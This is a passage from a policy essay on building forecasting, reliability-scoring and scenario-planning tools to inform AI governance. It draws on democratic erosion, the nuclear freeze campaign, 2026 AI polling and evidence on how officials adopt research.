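| A populist president appeals to voters over other institutions | Venezuela | Usually, for the same reason |
| The executive seizes power while opposition is weak | Tunisia, Brazil | Not if it can simply impose the result |
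| Elites collude | Indonesia, Guatemala | Not if private allies are strong enough |

In the first two cases the leader needs many people's support, and people who understood their own interests would refuse it. The author concedes that this argument fails if the majority really would gain, for example if a government took power from a minority and shared the benefits with everyone else. That exception could be large. Voters may also understand their interests and still put a short-term gain first.

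In the third case, a leader is powerful enough to ignore unpopularity. People may not have seen this coming and organised against it because the preparations were secret, or because each opponent was waiting for the others to move. In the fourth, officials and powerful private actors work together against the public interest.

The post also argues that informed citizens would strengthen the institutions that can resist attempts to gain power. If people saw that a better-funded Congress was in their interest, Congress would be more likely to vote itself the money. If everyone could see that an executive order was an attempt to gain power, the courts would be more likely to stand up to it. The doubts about how far legislators and judges respond to public opinion apply here too.

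The historical evidence is mixed. Boese and colleagues found that freedom of expression and civil society freedoms usually decline first when democracy erodes, which suggests that would-be autocrats see an informed public as an obstacle. But Levitsky and Ziblatt describe leaders capturing the courts and police first, and Sato and colleagues place the weakening of the separation of powers before the loss of media freedom. If that order is right, the public may learn what is happening only after the institutions that could have acted on it have lost their independence.

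The case is stronger for coups. Singh treats a coup largely as a coordination problem. Soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, so plotters try to control what everyone hears. A trusted public source that showed most units staying loyal could make the coup fail, but it would help the plotters if they controlled it.

### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for a mass movement on catastrophic risk is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It was simple enough for non-experts to judge. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied in New York, and that autumn voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them. In polls, about 70% of Americans supported a freeze.

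The proposed nuclear freeze never became binding policy. The House passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected a freeze later that year. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election by a landslide over Walter Mondale, who supported it. Voters could favour a freeze and still choose a president for other reasons.

Yet in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to the freeze campaign and the peace movements in Europe, which made a hard line politically damaging. Jeffrey Knopf argues that the campaign also helped bring the administration to strategic arms talks in 1982.

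Other scholars give more weight to the leaders. Beth Fischer dates Reagan's change of approach to early 1984, before Gorbachev took power, and attributes it largely to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war. Others credit Gorbachev, or argue that American missile deployments in Europe forced the Soviet Union to bargain. All these explanations can be partly true. Protest may have given a president who already disliked nuclear weapons a reason to act sooner, and it would probably have achieved less with one who didn't share that view.

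On that reading, the freeze changed policy without legislation, and it depended on a willing leader. For AI, the equivalent might be a president who still opposes the Sanders bill but announces safety talks with China because voters are frightened.

### What is missing in AI policy

Most Americans are already worried about AI, so a tool that informs the public of its possible dangers may make less difference than it would if people knew nothing of them. In a poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC, 2026). The first figure had hardly changed since February, when 63% said AI was developing too fast (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

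About two in three Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. Greater familiarity with AI does not seem to reassure people. Gallup (2026) found that familiarity and negative views had risen together in every age group, though other events could explain both.

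The public is already alarmed about AI in general, but people may still misunderstand which policies would help. Someone can believe that AI is moving too fast without knowing what a safety test measures, or whether one country's ban would last if another country kept developing AI.

How strongly voters care about an issue may better explain whether leaders act on it. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the midterms about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. A senator can ignore a concern that 64% of voters share if hardly any of them base their vote on it.

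Voters did act on AI when it affected them directly. They passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres, by Giella's count. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that their main worries were water, electricity and noise. In Texas, the winning candidates for governor and senator both campaigned on data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption. None of this does much to reduce the danger of losing control of an AI system, though it may show politicians that opposing the industry wins votes.

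The biggest gap, though, is in turning concern into law. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly between the two. Voters who cannot tell which party would do better have no obvious way to reward it. The local measures passed because people voted on the question itself. There is no national equivalent, so a vote in a national election combines a voter's view of AI with their views on prices, immigration and everything else.

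A public tool designed for this situation could show how each representative voted on AI bills, explain what a bill would do, and let legislators see how strongly their constituents feel. It would put little emphasis on persuading people that AI is risky. Such a tool would address the right gap, though whether tools like this can improve what people believe is a separate question.

### Polarisation and crude rules

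Some people who worry about AI would prefer that the public not get involved. They fear that mass attention would make AI safety a partisan issue, and that half the country would then oppose it on principle.

There are hints of this in the polls. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In the AP-NORC poll in September, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. That month Trump spoke out against slowing down, and the letters experiment suggests voters often follow their leaders. But the two pollsters worded their questions differently and used different samples, so the gap may not have grown that much. One pollster would have to ask the same question repeatedly to settle this.

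Even in September, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, and similar shares of both parties wanted human control to be a priority. The parties differed more on competition with China and harm to the environment. A campaign or tool that focused on human control would have a better chance of keeping support from both parties.

It is no longer possible to keep the public out of the debate about AI. AI is already a campaign issue, and Curi expects every presidential contender to face it before 2028. A funder can still affect how well informed the debate is.

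The worry about crude rules is harder to answer. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit is unrelated to how dangerous a model is, and a company can avoid it by building elsewhere. The superintelligence bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, that might cover any chatbot that can write a convincing lie. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

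A crude public demand can still lead to a precise law. The nuclear freeze movement demanded a stop to everything, but the 1987 treaty specified which missiles to destroy and how inspectors would check. Specialists worked out those details under public pressure. The Sanders bill would similarly leave much of the detail to the new department it would create, but the bill's definitions would bind that department from the start. A few dozen legislative staff and their expert advisers would need to get those definitions right, and a tool that tested each one against existing models before January could help them.

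## Matching the tool to the number of people who must use it

The right audience for a tool depends partly on how its benefit grows as more people use it. A tool that tests legal definitions could do most of its good even if only a few dozen legislative staff use it. But scoring politicians' honesty won't change how they behave if hardly any voters pay attention to the scores.

### Three ways the benefit can grow

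Suppose ten people will decide whether a company releases a new model, and a forecasting tool can estimate how likely the model's safeguards are to fail. If those ten use it, the tool might deliver 80% of its potential benefit. A thousand more users, such as other staff and outside evaluators, might add 15% by spotting mistakes, and a million members of the public might add the last 5%. This is a narrow-adoption tool, so the funder would get very little from a million users who didn't include those ten. Forethought warns that the wrong people may use a tool instead of the right ones.

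For some tools, the benefit is proportional to the number of users. An assistant that stops people from sending angry emails helps each user about equally, no matter who else has it. Ten users would bring a hundred-thousandth of the benefit that a million would, so the funder should look for the cheapest way to reach many people.

Other tools achieve little until enough people use them. Forethought's reliability tracker, which scores public figures on whether their past statements proved true, is probably one of these tools. Suppose a misleading claim would win a politician 4 of every 100 voters who don't use the tracker and lose 12 of every 100 who do. The claim would gain more voters than it lost until a quarter of voters used the tracker.

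| Share of voters using the tracker | Votes gained per 100 voters | Votes lost per 100 voters | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 25% | 3.0 | 3.0 | Break-even |
| 30% | 2.8 | 3.6 | No |

Below 25%, the tracker protects its users but doesn't change what the politician says. Above 25%, the politician becomes more honest, which benefits everyone, including people who have never heard of the tracker. Forethought expects most of the value of such tools to come from this second effect, and contrasts societies where people expect honesty and investigate suspected lies with societies where lying is so common that liars face no consequences. Real politicians would have different break-even points, so the change would be more gradual than in the table.

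The threshold is a share of whichever audience the speaker cares about, so fewer people need to use the tool when that audience is small. Forethought suggests that a company could use a reliability tracker internally to learn whose predictions are worth listening to. In a team of 40, a 25% threshold is ten people.

### Where each tool belongs

The placements below mostly follow the forum post *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. They are judgements, not measurements.

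| Tool | Who has to use it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | A few decision-makers | One person can act on a forecast that nobody else has seen |
| Scenario planning | A few decision-makers | It improves a plan, and few people write the plan |
| Background assistant | A few decision-makers, or any number of separate users | It helps only its own user, so its value depends on what that user decides |
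| Public-source analysis | Some journalists and analysts | Readers get the findings without the tool |
| Source tracing | Many people, for the largest gains | It works best when it covers most of what people read |
| Reliability scores and rhetoric highlighting (marking persuasive but misleading sentences) | Many people, for the largest gains | Speakers change only when enough of their audience would notice |
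| Coordination tools | Anywhere from two parties to most of civil society | Everyone whose cooperation matters has to take part |

The post's author disputes part of this placement in the same note. Source tracing, rhetoric highlighting and reliability scores need wide trust and use to achieve many of their benefits, but the author thinks they could still be valuable if only academics, lawyers and economists had them, because those professionals would use their political and advisory influence better. This seems right for benefits that come from the user's own judgement. A lawyer who discovers that a cited study doesn't support a claim can use that discovery even if nobody else traces sources.

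Giving the tool to a few people may even be right for deterrence. The politician in the example loses votes because voters learn about the lie, whether from the tracker or from a newspaper. A few dozen journalists could therefore replace millions of users, but only if 30% of voters read and believe their reports. If the reports reach 30% of voters but only half of those readers believe them, the politician gains 3.4 votes per 100 voters and loses 1.8, and so still has a reason to lie.

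Source tracing is harder to start on a small scale. Forethought thinks it makes most sense at scale, which leaves builders with little feedback while the system is incomplete. They can get around this by starting with parts that are useful by themselves, such as the citation-checking button, which helps its first user immediately.

Forecasting can also be a tool for the general public. If leaders already know about a danger and race anyway, a forecast of it may do more good by informing voters. A funder therefore has to consider which decision a tool is supposed to improve when classifying it.

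Coordination tools vary most in how many people must use them. A negotiation tool for two AI companies is useless to one of them alone and delivers nearly all its benefit once both use it. The engineers' pledge described earlier needed 30 signatures out of 50. Some of the outcomes hoped for in the post involve most of civil society, and no funder can directly pay for that many users.

### Why organisations may come first

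Forethought expects organisations to be the main early users of forecasting, scenario planning and public-source analysis, because these tools may demand a lot of the user's time and a lot of computing. Suppose a thorough scenario exercise costs $200 to run and takes two hours to set up and interpret. A ministry drafting a safety rule would hardly notice the expense, but very few private citizens would pay it. A newspaper with 500,000 readers could run the exercise once and publish the results for 0.04 cents per reader.

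Yet Forethought also believes these tools are most likely to be beneficial if broadly distributed, which sounds like advice to serve the public. The prediction about early users sounds more like advice to serve institutions.

Both can be true, because a tool's findings can reach many more people than the tool itself. Forethought compares this to weather satellites, which improve the forecasts that millions of people use, although almost nobody looks at the satellite data. Search engines could show forecasts next to ordinary results, and a newsletter could summarise public-source analysis. As the tools get cheaper, more people could use them directly.

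Broad distribution can also mean giving a tool to many organisations. If a hundred newspapers, unions, opposition parties and small governments have a good forecasting tool, no single ministry or company has a monopoly on good forecasts, even if most citizens never use the tool.

The two views do conflict when an organisation profits from keeping its findings private. A company that forecasts a rival's next launch will not publish the forecast. Early use by organisations could then widen the gap between those who can afford the best tools and everyone else. A funder can reduce this problem by choosing organisations whose job is to publish, or by requiring those it supports to release some findings.

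### Journalists, aides and academics

A funder who can afford to equip a few dozen offices could equip intermediaries instead of executives and officials. Intermediaries are also few enough to train in person.

When a reporter hears that an AI company has delayed a model, an analysis of public sources might point to a failed safety test or a shortage of chips. The reporter still has to phone people, but can ask them better questions. Forethought notes that such analysis currently takes too long for most news coverage, though large organisations and intelligence agencies can pay for it.

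A legislative aide has different needs. Carvao, in *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy*, expects most government use of AI to be mundane work such as summarising long documents, comparing proposals and reviewing comments. Aides do similar work for legislators. A good tool might go through 5,000 public comments on a draft rule and find the three that identify a loophole. Carvao also warns that when an agency changes its AI supplier, the new system may notice or miss different things. A senator who sees only the aide's memo would have no way to detect the difference.

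For academics, these tools are most useful before publication. If a reviewer finds that a paper's summary overstates its results, the summary can be corrected before anyone relies on it. Forethought also proposes tracking which features of a study make its results more likely to replicate. An academic could then tell a regulator how much weight to give a safety study.

Intermediaries can inform both decision-makers and the public. A reporter can tell the public what officials know, and officials read the article too. In September 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders would hold a private bipartisan briefing with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Cotra also writes for the public about how fast AI is accelerating AI research.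 A tool that improved her analysis would have helped both senators and ordinary readers.

Intermediaries such as newsrooms also spread their mistakes to their audiences. If thirty newsrooms rely on one tool and it misreads a company's accounts, their articles will agree, and readers may take the agreement as confirmation. Intermediaries, like other outsiders, can also do little about decisions that depend on secret evidence.

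### AI 2027: public work that reached officials

Some public work reaches leaders directly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of how companies might develop superhuman AI, with one ending in which they slow down and another in which they race. People wrote it, but it is the kind of work that AI scenario-planning tools are meant to produce. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for an accurate prediction and also hoped to "spark a broad conversation".

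*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, reported almost a million visitors to the scenario's website in the first few weeks. The website's designers put the total for 2025 at about five million, and guessed that articles, videos and posts about the scenario had reached about 100 million people. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as "read by millions". That may be true, but visitor counts can't establish it, since many people who open a long web page soon leave. The figure of 100 million is a much rougher estimate than the visitor counts.

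There is good evidence that the scenario reached one person at the top of government, Vice President JD Vance. He has said he read it, as Pearl (2026) notes in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, and Axios' *First look* (2026) also names him as a reader. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now speaks to legislators directly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) urged a Senate subcommittee to demand more transparency from AI companies and to shift computing power away from automating AI research. He may have been invited as much for his past work at OpenAI as for the scenario.

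It is much less clear that the scenario changed policy. In February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model led officials to begin reconsidering about a year later. The scenario may have prepared some of them to take that model seriously, but the timing gives little reason to think the scenario was the main cause.

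The scenario's reach also meant that many people misunderstood it, taking 2027 to be the date by which the authors expected superhuman AI. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, all earlier years together 10%, and spread the other 70% thinly over the following decades. That makes 2027 the most likely year, even though the forecaster thinks the event will probably happen later.

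That distinction is easy to lose on a podcast. When Kokotajlo's forecast moved later, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, described the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as angry at having been misled, and complained that the country had built its policy on speculation. Marcus also treated the danger as comfortably distant, which looks premature after METR's November assessment of Anthropic. In September 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. But the complaint about officials is still partly fair, because an official with a forecaster on staff could have asked what "2027" meant.

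On the other hand, Vance might never have accepted a briefing from a small safety nonprofit, and may have read the scenario because so many people were talking about it. Few forecasts become that famous, so a funder shouldn't count on repeating that success. The AI Futures Project works with both audiences. Its fundraising page, *AI Futures Project*, lists policymakers, companies, safety researchers and the public among the people it hopes to help, and mentions wargames for decision-makers. *AI 2040*, the project's sequel to the scenario, draws on conversations with policymakers and experts at frontier companies, and is available for anyone to read.

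### Classifying a new tool

A funder can place a new tool roughly by working through five questions:

1. Which decision or behaviour should change, and whose is it?
2. If only the 20 best-placed people used the tool, how much of the benefit would remain? If most of it would, the tool suits narrow adoption.
3. If 5% of the intended public used it, would that bring about a twentieth of the benefit or almost none? Almost none suggests a threshold.
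4. Do people have to use the tool themselves, or only hear and believe its findings? If hearing is enough, intermediaries may be the cheapest audience.
5. If there is a threshold, is there a smaller group, such as one profession or one company, in which the funder could afford to pass it?

A website that scores AI companies on whether they keep their safety promises would need to change the behavior of the companies' leaders. Twenty regulators could use the scores to decide whom to inspect first, which might provide a third of the possible benefit. The rest would come from customers, employees and investors who punish companies for bad scores. A company could probably ignore them if only 5% knew about its score, but they could learn it from newspapers without visiting the website. Fewer large business customers would need to know, since a few big contracts may matter more to a company than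 a million subscribers. The funder would do best to start with the regulators, some technology reporters and the purchasing departments of a few dozen large firms, and leave the public app for later.

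## Getting tools used by companies, governments and safety researchers

Choosing regulators as a tool's first users is much easier than getting them to use it. Suppose a government will decide on March 1 whether to require outside safety tests of new AI models, and a builder wants officials to use a forecasting and briefing tool for that decision. The builder has to complete six steps, and failing at any one can waste the work on the rest.

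| Step | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Find a decision with a date | The office wants to "explore AI" but has nothing to decide | Friendly meetings, and no questions for the tool |
| Find the person who prepares it | The builder wins over the minister, but an adviser writes the advice | A successful demonstration, then no logins |
| Win an internal champion | The only enthusiast is too junior, or changes jobs | Use stops when one person leaves |
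| Meet security rules | Staff may not give the tool the documents that matter | Staff use it only on public material |
| Fit the existing briefing | The tool produces a separate report that nobody has to read | People open the report after the decision, or never |
| Check use at the moment of decision | The builder counts users and stops there | High satisfaction, but nobody can name a choice that changed |

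### Mayors and tax letters

Getting leaders to use these tools isn't worth doing if they ignore new information. The best experimental evidence that they don't is *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments with mayors and other municipal officials in Brazil.

The first tested whether research changes officials' beliefs. In it, 764 officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result in the first round moved about 37% of the way from their guess towards the study's figure. At that rate, an official who expected a gain of 20 points and then read about a gain of 10 would end up at about 16.

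Officials varied widely around that average. About 28% did not change their estimates at all, though some may have made changes too small for the answer scale to record. Officials changed their estimates more in response to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than statistical theory would suggest. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials dismissed results that contradicted their views. This is encouraging for anyone whose tool will produce unwelcome results, though these officials did not have billions of dollars at stake.

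The second experiment tested whether information changes policy. The researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% used reminder letters. Attending the session raised use by about 10 percentage points.

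The effect of an invitation was smaller than the effect of attending, because most invited mayors did not come. For every 100 invitations, about 38 mayors attended and about four extra municipalities used the letters. The 10-point estimate for attending is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Still, the information seems to have spread beyond the mayors. Tax officials in the invited mayors' municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, perhaps because the mayors went home with a printed brief they could pass on.

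All this is weak evidence about AI decisions that require a sacrifice. A reminder letter is cheap, annoys few people and brings in money the mayor wants. Several trials had already shown that it works, and the mayors heard about it at an event run by an organisation they trusted. By contrast, a company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, and nobody can run a trial in which only half the world gets the model. The Brazilian result mostly supports the modest claim that leaders act on good information when doing so is easy and suits them.

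Some AI decisions fit that description. Adding two days of testing, lowering the threshold for an alert or rewording a legal definition may take little time or money. A builder is more likely to change one of those decisions than to persuade a chief executive to give up a launch.

### Why forecasting has rarely caught on

Forecasting is a reasoning tool that few governments or large companies rely on, even though people have known for decades how to make well-calibrated forecasts and how to train others to make them. Downing Street, for example, set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it.

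One explanation is that forecasting threatens people's status. A scored record shows how often a senior official was wrong, and it can also show that a junior analyst did better. Someone who rose to the top on a reputation for good judgement has little to gain from such a record.

Leaders may also mistrust a forecaster's track record. An average score over 300 questions is little reassurance to a minister making one irreversible decision. That average is the best guide available if the decision resembles those questions, but many decisions about AI don't, and in those cases the minister's doubt is reasonable.

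A more basic problem is that forecasts often don't cover what a leader wants to know. The financial columnist Matt Levine gives the example of the bidding war for Warner. Prediction markets let people bet on who would win, but a big shareholder such as BlackRock mainly wanted to know how each outcome would affect its investments. BlackRock's chief investment strategist, Wei Li, has dismissed single-number long-term forecasts and prefers scenarios.

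The minister deciding on March 1 has the same problem. A 70% chance that another country will pass a testing law by 2028 is interesting, but doesn't say whether to pass one here. Forecasts that depend on the minister's choice are more useful. With invented numbers:

| | Require outside tests | Don't require them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a leading company delays its next model here by six months | 25% | 5% |
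| Chance that a model with a serious flaw goes on sale here this year | 4% | 12% |

The minister can now see that accepting a 20-point higher risk of a delay would lower the risk of a serious flaw by 8 points.

Even this table may leave out what the minister cares about, such as whether the finance ministry will refuse to pay for the tests. Some forecasters think such omissions are the real reason their work has so little influence. They argue that every decision already relies on a prediction, because a minister who chooses a rule has some idea, often unspoken, of what it will do. That idea determines which questions the minister thinks are worth asking. A forecast that arrives afterwards doesn't change it, so in their view leaders have to help build the model of the problem themselves.

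Michael Story, looking back on time spent in Downing Street, recalled that Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, had found explanations of what was going on among the most useful material he received during the pandemic, and rated them above forecasts. A forecast of 50,000 cases by Friday gives a minister reason to worry, but an explanation of how the virus spreads also helps the minister decide what to do about it.

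This argument rests mostly on anecdotes like that one. Its supporters point out that foresight, an older discipline built around workshops and scenarios, has gained more access to people in power than forecasting has. But that may be because a vague scenario about the 2030s rarely contradicts what a leader already wanted to do. A model that a minister helped to build may contain the minister's mistakes, and somebody still has to check it against events.

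The two approaches can work together. The Forecasting Research Institute has published a method in which experts take a large question, such as the long-term risk from AI, and name the earlier events that would most change their answer. The method then ranks those events by how informative each would be. A builder could spend two hours doing this with the people responsible for the March decision, and then have the tool forecast the events they chose.

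Ministers seldom have two hours to spare, but the advisers who draft their briefings might. These advisers also know things that no tool can look up. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* points out that a language model offers little insight into which officials and ministers really make a decision, or what they think. The paper also expects AI to disrupt officials' control over what reaches ministers, because a minister can now ask an AI tool and arrive at a meeting with superficial talking points. Builders who go straight to ministers may therefore make opponents of the advisers.

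### Champions and existing documents

Officials often fail to use good evidence, even when they have no reason to doubt it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in 30 US cities. In each trial, a city department and a team of behavioural scientists had tested a new or reworded message to residents, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines. Conditions for adopting the changes were very favourable, because the changes were cheap, the evidence came from the city's own residents and city staff had helped design the test.

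The cities went on to use what they had tested in only 27% of cases. The trial results made little difference, as cities kept 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had no effect or did harm. Experts surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had predicted 47% and 11%. Forgetting does not seem to explain this, since 14 of the 15 staff members who said they remembered their results got them right.

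Whether the city already sent such a message mattered most. Cities adopted the new version in 67% of trials that changed an existing message (14 of 21), but in only 12% of trials where the message was new (6 of 52). In the other 46, they stopped sending anything. Cities did not choose at random which messages to create from scratch, so something else could explain part of the gap. But the gap was just as large between messages within the same city, and DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the Brazilian data.

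For the March decision, this means putting the tool's output into a document that officials will write anyway. In Britain, this is the submission, which sets out a decision and officials' advice for a minister. A table of forecasts on the submission's second page will reach the minister without anyone having to remember to visit a new website.

Redbox, a British government chatbot, is another example. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team inside government, built it so that civil servants could summarise documents and draft text securely. According to DSIT's *Redbox*, the chatbot had 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, Downing Street and the science and technology department by February 2025, and was gaining about 150 a week. It eventually had more than 6,000 users, who held about 25 conversations each over its lifetime.

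The Incubator announced in October 2025 that it would close Redbox, its general AI assistant, as its *Insights* page records. Departments could by then buy general assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, so the small team behind Redbox moved on to other work. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* describes the closure as part of a wider shift towards replacing old government computer systems. Neither reason implies that users disliked Redbox.

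One offshoot of Redbox survived, a version that the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had adapted for its own staff. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how DBT replaced the blank chat window with tools for particular tasks. One tool checks draft submissions for unclear arguments and weak evidence. A policy adviser called it "an independent pair of eyes" and thought it prevented drafts from coming back for correction. This is a single favourable comment, published by the team that runs the product. Still, given that DBT's version survived, a funder who wants to build something lasting should probably leave general assistants to the big suppliers.

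A tool also needs someone inside the office to push for it. In the American study, cities adopted 33% of the tested messages when the staff member who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19% when that person had left. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. City employees told DellaVigna and colleagues that priority from decision-makers would help most, ahead of money, staff and training, and that reminders and stronger evidence would help least.

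One champion inside an organisation is seldom enough. An adviser has to use the tool, and someone more senior has to ask for the results. If a director asks to see the forecasts in every draft, the adviser has a reason to keep using the tool in a busy week. The builder should also train a second adviser early, in case the first changes jobs within a few months.

### Security rules

Staff are usually not allowed to give a tool the documents that matter most. According to DBT's *Redbox*, before Redbox, DBT staff could use public chatbots but could not give them classified information. A tool with that restriction can summarise a newspaper article about AI companies but not a company's confidential reply to the government. DBT's current system accepts documents marked Official Sensitive, cites the exact page behind each statement and labels AI-written text.

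Staff who are allowed to use a tool may still avoid it if they are unsure what the rules permit. When the UK's Department for Business and Trade tried out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, users confused it with a similarly named product that had different protections. Some held back, including one who kept "worrying that the information might be sensitive", according to the department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The British tax authority, HMRC, makes staff complete a 90-minute course before they can switch Copilot on. HMRC planned to have 50,000 licences in 2026, according to Horton's *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (2025).

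Security requirements can also force an office to use a weaker model. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examiners who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The agencies required all claims data to stay inside the state's secure system. That ruled out the leading commercial models, so the team trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3, a model released in 2024 that anyone can download.

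A ministry or a regulator may face the same choice. If the builder demonstrates the tool with the best model on the market and then installs a much weaker one, officials will reasonably feel cheated. The forecasting results described earlier came from the best bots of 2026, and a small model on a secure server may do much worse, so the builder has to test the version that officials will use.

### Checking the decision itself

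Once a tool is in use, the easiest things to measure are logins, satisfaction and time saved. British departments have measured all three for Copilot. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 employees of 12 organisations had licences. The government announced an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates with no comparison group.

The Department for Work and Pensions ran a better designed study, which surveyed people who had a licence and similar colleagues who did not, and adjusted for differences such as grade and enthusiasm for AI. DWP (2026) estimated that having a licence saved 19 minutes a day. But the people with licences had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and the department still relied on people's own reports of how long their work took.

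DBT's evaluation of Copilot shows that users can be satisfied with a tool without clear evidence that it makes them more productive. Of the 300 people who returned usable diaries, 72% were satisfied with Copilot, but only about 30% of licence holders used it on a typical working day. DBT found no robust evidence that time savings had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. The department had collected little data on productivity, so the evaluation doesn't settle whether Copilot improved it.

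DBT also watched 11 people do short tasks. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately than the others, and in about 13 minutes compared with 42. But Copilot users were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The test included only 11 people, but it suggests that an average across all tasks can hide both large benefits and harm.

None of this measures judgement. An adviser who saves 19 minutes a day may give the minister exactly the same advice, only sooner.

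The Colorado trial came closer, because it measured the quality of the work. Examiners often have to send follow-up questions to a worker or an employer before deciding a claim, and the tool suggested topics and drafted the questions. Eight examiners worked through real past claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. Six reviewers then compared the questionnaires in pairs, without knowing how each had been written.

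All eight examiners found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers had no clear preference for the questions written with its help. Examiners could quickly confirm with the tool that there was little to ask about easy claims, but on hard claims they spent as long correcting the draft as they had saved by not writing it.

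Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent by 54% to 31%, though with only 90 comparisons that could be luck. They also preferred what the examiners wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The examiners may have been unusually good, or may have taken more care because they had time and knew that somebody would review their work. Comparing the tool's drafts only with the original questionnaires would have credited the tool with an improvement that the examiners achieved without it.

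Two of the eight examiners were a promising exception. They said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed, and their work, which was worse than their colleagues' without the tool, was as good with it. Two people are too few to prove anything, but a tool might plausibly help a new legislative aide more than someone with 20 years' experience. A better model might also have helped all eight.

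For the March decision, the builder could ask the adviser to write down a recommendation, the main reasons and a confidence level before opening the tool, and again afterwards. Reviewers who don't know which version is which could then compare the two. This would help show whether the recommendation improved, since a tool can also lead an official to a worse position by flattering them. The builder should also find out whether the forecasts were kept in the final submission or mentioned in the meeting.

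One decision isn't enough to show that a tool works. An office that writes 20 submissions a year could use the tool on ten of them, chosen at random. Ten is too few to detect a small improvement in quality, but enough to notice if nobody is using the tool.

### Inside AI companies

An outside builder can do much less at a frontier AI company, because no company will upload its private test results to a small nonprofit's server. Somebody inside has to run the tool. The builder can publish code that employees install themselves, go to work for the company, or give the tool to evaluators such as METR that already have access to the company's private evidence.

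Companies have strong reasons to build tools that speed up their own research, but less reason to build one that assembles the best case against a launch. Outside funding would probably make more difference for the second kind of tool.

Release decisions suit the six steps fairly well. They have dates, and safety staff already write recommendations for the company's leaders, which could include the tool's forecasts. Finding the right champion is harder. If only the safety team uses the tool, product managers may discount its forecasts because they expect that team to always argue for delay.

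It would help if the heads of product and safety agreed on questions before testing starts, such as "Will anyone publish a way around this model's safeguards within 30 days of release?" They and the tool would each give a probability. Suppose the head of product gives 10%, the head of safety 60% and the tool 45%. If somebody publishes a method on day 12, everyone can see that the head of safety's forecast was closest.

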